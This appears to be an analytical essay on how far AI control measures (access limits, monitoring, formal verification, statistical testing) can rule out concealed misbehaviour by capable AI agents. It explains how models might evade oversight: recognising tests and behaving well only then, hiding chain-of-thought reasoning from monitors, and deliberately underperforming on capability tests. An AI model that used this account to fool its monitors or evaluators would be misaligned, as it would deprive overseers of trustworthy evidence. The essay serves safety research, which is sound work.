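# Limits of control-based safety for capable AI: what it can and cannot do about concealed misbehaviour

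## Ruling out hidden misbehaviour versus limiting it

Control-based safety, which researchers usually call "AI control", is a set of measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system without assuming that the system's aims are good. Most of the measures come from computer security and ordinary office practice. They include limits on which files, accounts and machines a system can touch, records of what it does, reviewers who read those records, and ways of stopping it quickly. Much of the field's work concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. An agent can do harm, such as deleting a database, before anyone has read its output.

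Developers want control measures because they cannot yet be sure that training gives a model the aims they intended. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment research at Google DeepMind, described the problem in an interview for Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026): if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?" *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had already described two lines of defence for systems that match the most skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. The first is training that tries to produce an aligned model. The second, in case training fails, is access limits and monitoring that treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank's security department treats staff. The position paper *Position* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system tends to act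 on the intended values, from controllability, which concerns whether people can halt, constrain or redirect it. A system can have either without the other, since a well-aligned model might run with no restrictions and a model with terrible aims might be confined to a sealed machine where it can do very little.

Oversight means observing and reviewing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish it from control mainly by timing. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, while oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, to detect and repair. For example, a rule that blocks large payments is control, while an auditor's review of last month's ledger is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if some control backs it up, since an alarm is useless when nobody can act on it. AI developers use "control"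 more broadly, to include monitoring and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to test a safeguard. In that usage, oversight is one part of control-based safety, alongside measures that restrict or stop the AI.

### Three claims about concealment

Concealment means a model hiding misbehaviour, an ability or an aim from the people and tools checking it. For example, a model might take a forbidden shortcut and leave it out of its summary, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill. People arguing about concealment tend to confuse three claims: that a particular model is concealing something, that a more capable model could, and that no safeguard can prove a model is concealing nothing.

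Each claim needs its own support. To show that a particular model is concealing something, we need evidence about that model, such as a caught case. The claim that a more capable model could do so rests on an argument about abilities, which may be right even if every model now in use is honest. The claim that safeguards cannot prove a model honest is about the safeguards and implies nothing about how any model behaves. Similarly, an owner's inability to prove that a bookkeeper is honest is no evidence either way about whether the bookkeeper steals. People also make the opposite mistake when they conclude from years without a discovered deception that the safeguards would have found one.

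Nobody has shown that any set of safeguards can rule out concealment by a sufficiently capable model. A stronger claim is that no safeguard ever could. Manheim and Homewood cite researchers who think robust control is fundamentally impossible, but they themselves say only that it is "far from clear" that anyone can achieve it for the most advanced systems. A developer deciding what to release does not have to settle that question. Without proof that concealment can be ruled out, the developer needs to ask how likely a harmful attempt is to succeed and how much damage it would do before somebody stops it, both of which safeguards can change.

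What a more capable model could hide still matters, because it determines how far we can trust a clean result, meaning a test, audit or period of monitoring that found nothing wrong. Covert capability is a model's ability to undermine the oversight that assesses and restrains it without leaving evidence that anyone notices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based much of its August 2026 risk report on the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capability. (A risk report is a developer's published argument about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. This one moved the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).) Another post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, traces how many later steps depend on that claim. The reasoning is roughly that Anthropic has not observed certain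 kinds of misbehaviour and its models would struggle to hide them, so they are probably absent.

That inference is sound as long as the middle step holds. Once a model can hide things well, monitors are about as likely to flag nothing with a deceptive model as with an honest one, so the developer learns little from a clean result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens clean results. A model that recognises the test may behave well until the test ends, in which case it doesn't need to evade the monitors.

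### The bookkeeper

Suppose the bookkeeper who pays a small firm's suppliers may be stealing. The owner cannot see into the bookkeeper's mind but can limit the harm. Reach is the systems, data, money and permissions that a person or a model can affect, and it caps the harm. An opportunity is an occasion when a harmful attempt could succeed, such as a payment that nobody else checks. Detection time runs from the first theft until a person or tool flags it. Response time runs from the flag until the stealing stops, for example because the bank has frozen the bookkeeper's access.

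A spending limit reduces reach but doesn't change the number of unwatched payments. A second signature removes opportunities by blocking payments that the co-signer would refuse. A monthly audit shortens detection time without making the bank react any faster. With a limit of $2,000 a day, an audit every 30 days, and two days to freeze the account, the loss stops at about $64,000, provided the first audit spots the theft. Every check has a catch rate, the share of a given kind of misbehaviour that it detects, and an audit that misses half of all false invoices may let the theft run into a second or third month.

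These safeguards reduce the most the owner can lose, but they don't prove that the bookkeeper is honest. A bookkeeper who steals nothing and one who steals skilfully within the limit can give the auditor the same ledger.

Workplace fraud can continue for months while the accounts look normal. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 investigated cases, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median was 8 months in organisations with surprise audits and 16 months in those without. This comparison is observational, and organisations that use surprise audits probably differ in other ways. The sample also includes only detected frauds, and the Association concedes that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

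A background check is the nearest office equivalent to examining a model's aims before release. In the same data, employers had run one on the future fraudster in 64% of cases, and 88% of those checks raised no red flag, so people with clean checks did go on to commit fraud. There may have been nothing to find on some of them at the time, and the figure doesn't measure how many fraudsters the checks kept out.

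Several safeguards together help less than their number suggests if one cause can defeat them all (a shared failure). A co-signer who is in on the theft and also prepares the auditor's papers defeats both the second signature and the audit. In the ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more, though this may be partly because larger schemes need more people.

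### Why capability counts twice

An AI agent differs from a bookkeeper in speed and scale. It might act far faster than any single rogue employee, as Fortune notes, so a monthly audit that suits a small firm could come much too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that agents that work for longer also have more opportunities to misbehave, and describes failures in internal use that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one reason for stronger monitoring and containment.

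A more capable model could do more harm and is better able to avoid notice. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, grade these two abilities separately in Google DeepMind's plan for its internal agents. The plan has four levels of increasingly demanding detection measures, based on how well a model can evade detection, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how well it can carry out an attack. They accept review after the fact for minor, reversible actions, but want the system to block something like a major cyber attack before it happens.

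The two effects multiply, so a new model that can do twice the damage per day and stay unnoticed for twice as long could cause four times the loss under unchanged safeguards. ACFE's figures show a similar pattern. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost $50,000, while frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. Seniority, though different from skill, also gives people more reach and more ways around checks.

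Better AI can also strengthen the defence. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI for oversight too. They expect monitoring in particular to improve with capability. Their plan assumes that abilities will rise without large sudden jumps, and they do not claim that it would protect against arbitrarily capable systems. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether AI checkers improve as fast as the models they check, and on whether people can trust the checkers.

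### How companies run agents today

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read files, run commands or browse the web. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, including only products that can pursue a broad goal, make at least three tool calls unaided and write to a computer. Permissions determine which folders an agent may change, which accounts it may use and which actions need approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for approval by default, and users clicked yes 97% of the time. In August 2026 an automated check became the default for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automated check blocked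 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Because the danger was in plain view, the test is weak evidence of how well either safeguard would catch a model that disguises what it does. Anthropic writes that the automated check "does not eliminate risk".

Companies can also log what an agent does and read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. At Google DeepMind, other AI systems review an agent's reasoning and actions, and a prototype for coding agents passes suspicious cases to people. Shah and Flynn track the share of traffic the monitors cover, the share of misbehaviour they catch and the response time. The prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks, and most of its flags came from agents misreading a request or being overeager, with no sign of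 hostile intent. That is reassuring only about the cases it flagged. Shah and Flynn expect that reading the chain of thought will not be enough once models learn to hide their reasoning, and Manheim and Homewood had already pointed out that a log audit finds an error only if the auditors can recognise what happened. Outsiders can see little of what other companies do. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries in their index. They also found that nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a flaw in one of those families could cause failures across many products.

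### Which evidence answers which question

Only mathematical proof is directly relevant to whether anyone can rule out concealed misbehaviour in general. Other evidence is about how often and how quickly safeguards work, and how much harm they prevent.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Could any general method of checking rule out concealment, and under what assumptions? |
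| Statistics of clean results and caught cases | How common could misbehaviour still be after many checks that found nothing? |
| Experiments with a planted secret | How often do auditors find a hidden flaw that somebody put there on purpose? |
| Real incidents | What went wrong in actual use, and how long did detection and response take? |
| Practice in other fields | How do institutions manage adversaries they cannot rule out? |
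| Calculation | How much expected harm does a given cut in reach, opportunity or detection time remove? |
| Risk reports and outside reviews | What does a developer claim about its own models, and does the argument survive scrutiny? |
| Expert judgement | Do informed people expect safeguards to keep up with capability, and where do they disagree? |

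## What mathematical proofs say about ruling out concealment

No procedure can read an arbitrary computer program and always answer correctly whether it will ever do harm. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, so better tools will not overturn it. It is the strongest support for the view that nobody can rule out concealment in general. But the theorem is about a single procedure that must work on every possible program, and people disagree about how much of it applies to a developer who wants to know about one model.

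### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A property of behaviour depends on what the program does, for example whether it will ever print a customer's password. The theorem does not cover how a program is written, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. To "decide" a question, an algorithm must always finish and always be right, so the theorem does not rule out procedures that sometimes err or sometimes give no answer.

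The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this. If a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then loops forever if the result is "finishes" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about that program, so a perfect tester can't exist.

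Suppose a company has a perfect harm checker, and somebody wants to know whether a program P finishes on an input I. They write a new program that runs P on I in isolation and then deletes the customer database. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, because only then does it reach the deletion. The harm checker's verdict would therefore solve the halting problem for every P and I. That is impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

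*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this reduction to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The paper divides containment into two functions. The first predicts whether running a program R on data D, the state of the world, will harm humans. The second blocks the run if the first predicts harm. The reduction shows that no function can predict harm correctly for every R and D, so the blocking function has no fully reliable prediction to act on. To extend this result from programs in general to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine can run any program and can take at least one action that harms people.

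Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They note that people make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, which in the best case means "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A safeguard that failed once in a billion cases would be compatible with the theorem. The Max Planck Society, where two of the co-authors worked, headlined its summary *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim.

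A checker can also be designed never to certify an unsafe system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes a three-way trade-off in which no verifier for highly general systems can

 avoid ever certifying an unsafe system, certify every safe one and also finish in a reasonable time. A developer who gives up on certifying every safe system can use a checker that approves only what it can prove safe. Rice's theorem permits such a checker, but it is less useful because it also refuses some safe systems.

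### What 99 inputs reveal about the hundredth

The checker in Rice's theorem can read the program's code, but many tests of AI models only observe behaviour. The limits of these tests follow from a simpler argument. Suppose a system receives a whole number from 1 to 100 and should always reply "OK". System A always does. System B does too, except that it releases a password when it receives 73. A checker that tests every number except 73 gets the same 99 replies from both systems, so however it analyses them, it has to give both systems the same verdict. It therefore either passes system B, which is unsafe, or fails system A, which is harmless.

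Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help either. As long as A and B answer alike, the checker asks them the same questions, and B's flaw could be on the number it leaves out. Choosing at random does help, because a checker that leaves out one random number has only a 1 in 100 chance of missing B's flaw. If random tests find no flaw, we can use statistics to put an upper bound on how common flaws might be.

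Choosing which inputs to inspect at random is much less useful if the system can distinguish a test from real use. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, quotes the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to cut emissions only during monitoring. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed those engines. A model with evaluation awareness could likewise misbehave only on inputs that its developer does not inspect.

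Real models also accept far more than 100 inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows $10^{50}$ possible ten-fragment prompts. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{41}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Current models accept prompts as long as a shelf of books, and Vassilev (2025) notes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no organisation could test every possible prompt. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that a property holds across an unlimited range of inputs.

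Looking inside the system gets around this. If system A's code is a single line that replies "OK" to any number, one step of reasoning covers all 100 numbers without testing. Developers have their models' weights, the values that determine what a neural network computes, so in principle they could reason about every input at once, but the amount of work required makes this difficult.

### The cost of checking a neural network

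Many simple neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is ordinary arithmetic and easy to analyse. But each unit may or may not output zero, so a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$. Verification tools can skip many of these, though nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

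According to Großmann, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Here, a solution would be an input that makes the network misbehave, which anyone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

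Bergsträßer and colleagues (also in Großmann's survey) found a harsher result for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. In this version, each attention step picks out a single position in the text, and verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete. Problems in that group can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and mathematicians have proved that no fast method solves them all. Commercial models differ from this idealised version. All these results also describe the worst case, as Großmann stresses, so some networks and some properties may be easy to check.

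Until recently, researchers usually presumed that NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP) take exponential time in the worst case. The standard formal version was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero.

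OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Its proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

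NP-hardness alone therefore no longer justifies presuming that a problem takes exponential time to solve. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but Computational Complexity points out that they could still be true. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, remains open. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

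The refutation has no practical use yet for verifying AI models. The algorithm works on formulas like those in 3-SAT, and rewriting another problem as such a formula can add so many variables that the speedup disappears. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Still, the refutation weakens predictions that verification will always take too much computation, since some of them rested on a conjecture that turned out to be false. Rice's theorem has been proved, so it can't be undermined in the same way.

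Yampolskiy reports a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can't be detected by any efficient test, even when the inspector has the model's full code. The proof concerns deliberately planted flaws, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such flaws.

### From the theorems to a particular model

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is the best-known reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. It accepts their theorem but disputes the conclusion that superintelligence cannot be contained. No procedure can predict every program, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers study particular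 programs and can write them to be easy to check. Designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

I think the strongest answer to CSER comes from how companies use AI agents today.

 

Coding agents write and run programs, so they come close to meeting the assumption that the system can run any program, which CSER thought designers could avoid. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that this generality is hard to give up, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within the narrow limits that existing verification methods require. Neural networks also get their behaviour from training, so no engineer has written that behaviour to be easy to check. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

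Defenders of verification can answer that real computers are finite. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting advanced AI to machines that are guaranteed to halt. In the database example, if the operator stops every job after an hour, anyone can find out whether P finishes in time by running it in isolation for an hour, so the question is no longer undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a check covers one fixed configuration, may still take an impractical amount of time, and no longer holds once the system modifies itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Having a more capable AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to verify the supervisor.

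The objection about cost is hard to answer for large models. The objection about self-modification is weaker against control, because an operator can forbid unapproved changes and examine each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita counts sealed environments and similar restrictions as sacrifices of generality. Control-based safety consists largely of such restrictions, so his result is mainly an argument against guarantees for an unrestricted system.

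A proof that a particular model conceals nothing would also need a mathematical definition of concealment. Großmann argues that human values and intentions are too contested and changeable to serve as a fixed target, but accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. "Never misleads its overseers" is much closer to human values and intentions than to a narrow target. Whether a summary is misleading depends on what the reader already knows and what the model left out, which are both hard to formalize. No theorem forbids such a proof, but the lack of a definition and the difficulty of checking make it infeasible for now.

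Two broader impossibility arguments are less convincing than Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is "unmonitorable", meaning that nobody can accurately predict all of a system's advanced capabilities before they appear. He gives several reasons: new abilities can emerge unplanned, a system may cooperate only until it is powerful enough not to, observation may change its behaviour, and some processes have no shortcut that would reveal the outcome early. These are plausible reasons to distrust tests before release, but not a mathematical proof. Control also usually requires less than the monitoring he describes. An auditor can stop a bookkeeper's theft by noticing a false invoice soon enough, without having predicted the bookkeeper's talent for forgery.

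Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev, at the US standards agency NIST, adapts this incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters around a model. He notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find these prompts. It seems doubtful that his conclusion follows from the proof, because the unprovable statements in it are about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The conclusion also cannot hold for every possible filter, since one that refuses every prompt would let no harmful ones through. It may well hold for every useful filter, but that needs a separate argument.

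### Proving things about the software around the model

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving properties of the software that surrounds a model. Suppose the bank proves that its payment software never releases more than $2,000 a day from the firm's account. The proof covers every instruction the bookkeeper could send, so it holds however dishonest or clever the bookkeeper is. Similarly, a proof that an agent's permission check never allows a write outside one folder would not depend on the agent's aims. The check is a short program that engineers can design for verification, as CSER recommends, and the model only supplies its inputs.

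Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Fuzzing can miss a crash if nobody tries the input that causes it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to the size limit causes a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a system that checks each step mechanically, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.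 Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope, which also shows what the proofs leave out.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|
| 239 test entry points in the 123 libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
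| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, and any way the real machine differs from the model |
| No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a built-in check) | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| The compiled code of the test programs | The aims and behaviour of any AI model that uses the libraries |

The last row matters most for concealment. An agent with permission to email customers can send a misleading message through software that never crashes, just as the bookkeeper can submit a false $1,900 invoice under the $2,000 limit. Proofs about the software can make the limits on a model's reach much more dependable, but they can't show what the model will do within those limits.

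Some proofs show more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, follows its published specification. Developers could build a larger system from parts with proofs like this one, provided they also prove that the parts fit together. For example, a proof that a permission check works correctly does not protect a folder if another program can write to that folder without calling the check.

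The value of a proof then depends on the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write that AI has made proofs easier to produce and that the bottleneck is now choosing specifications and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. If an untrusted model writes both the specification and the proof, it could leave out the case that matters, and the proof checker would still accept the result. People therefore need to read the specification themselves, or have someone they trust read it, even when a machine writes the proof.

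## What clean tests and caught cases can show

Proofs about the surrounding software don't show what an agent does with the permissions it has. To find out, developers run tests, review real work and count the misbehaviour they find. If they find none, they can put an upper bound on how common misbehaviour is, as long as the cases they examined resemble the rest and their checks would have detected a failure. Both conditions can fail when an agent conceals its misbehaviour.

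### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and the uses are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of another. The chance that $n$ trials all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

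For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number could be zero, since the bound is the highest rate that the trials do not rule out, not a best guess. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean trials.

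Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

When testing AI models, it is easy to get $n$, the number of independent trials, wrong. Ten thousand prompts generated from 50 templates may provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted different tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted tasks with between 5 and 30 attempts. None of these counts can simply be used as $n$, and a 0% reported without a count might be a small nonzero rate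 rounded down.

A model's measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma almost never did, so counting gibberish as a failure would make GPT-OSS look much worse and barely change Gemma's failure rate.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

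Engineers who certify aircraft software ran into this limit decades ago. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. These systems are so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

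Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program with $t_0$ failure-free hours will run for another $t$ hours is

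$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 and a 90% chance of failing within the next 9,000. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million, the observer essentially has to believe it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so few test programmes would find them.

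AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a test may take only seconds. Butler and Finelli accept that fast tests can help. If a system received one input a month in use and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. But someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which they note often takes longer than producing it. The test inputs must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another environment.

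A software fix can introduce a new fault, so hours of failure-free running before the fix are weaker evidence about the program afterwards. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour much more broadly than a typical software fix, so a long clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

One solution, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is to design the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on any one component being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate, redundant safety mechanisms. The same reasoning supports limiting what an AI agent can affect. If a failure can cost at most $2,000, the owner can tolerate a failure rate that testing can establish.

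### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

Counting failures also discards information, since some clean trials come closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse the same harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

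Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then gave each answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose 25 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each of those is 500 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimate for the original is

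$$\frac{25}{500} \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.0001.$$

A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have had a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In the reported tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

Other methods break a rare event into more common stages. If one attempt in ten gets past each of six stages, the chance of passing them all is one in a million, but a tester can measure each stage with a few hundred samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It notes that some earlier methods often return exactly zero for the rarest events because the search finds no example. A developer could easily take such a zero to mean that the model is safe. *Weighted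 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead devotes more of the sampling to partial answers that seem to be leading to the rare event, and reports gains on larger modern models as well.

All of these methods estimate how often a specified event happens, but a developer also wants to know how likely the riskiest of many future prompts is to produce bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces a given bad behaviour and converted it into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within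 a factor of ten of the true risk. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, though they caution that a model's choices there may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is no information. But the forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and small differences between them can matter. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request 25 times, in ways not designed to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst rewording.

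### When the model behaves differently under test

All these calculations assume that a model's tests are a sample of its real use, which is false if the model behaves differently when watched. Ten thousand clean tests of such a model are evidence that it rarely misbehaves in tests, but they put no upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

Partial recognition also weakens the result. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but acts in the remaining 5% as it would in real use. Only 500 of the 10,000 tests are then informative, so the upper bound rises from 0.0003 to $3/500 = 0.006$, and ten million uses could contain 60,000 failures. Similarly, if reviewers would catch only 20% of failures, 10,000 clean trials give the same bound as 2,000 trials with perfect detection, which is 0.0015. In practice the developer doesn't know either percentage, so can't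 reliably correct for them.

Running several kinds of test may not help much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Its results on a coding test, a simulated office and a set of tempting questions all depend on that strategy, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. Together they can reveal no more about the model's real aims than the strategy itself does. If honest and dishonest models both adopt the strategy of behaving well, the results provide no information about those aims.

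Developers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations between users and ChatGPT, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and compared these rates with those after release. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

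In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often behaviours would occur after a model's release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half after release, the method got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest miss was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

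Replay is a large improvement on artificial tests for common misbehaviour, but it is much weaker for rare or well-hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues also rely on graders that read the model's chain of thought to spot deception, so the method would lose much of its value if models learned to obscure their reasoning.

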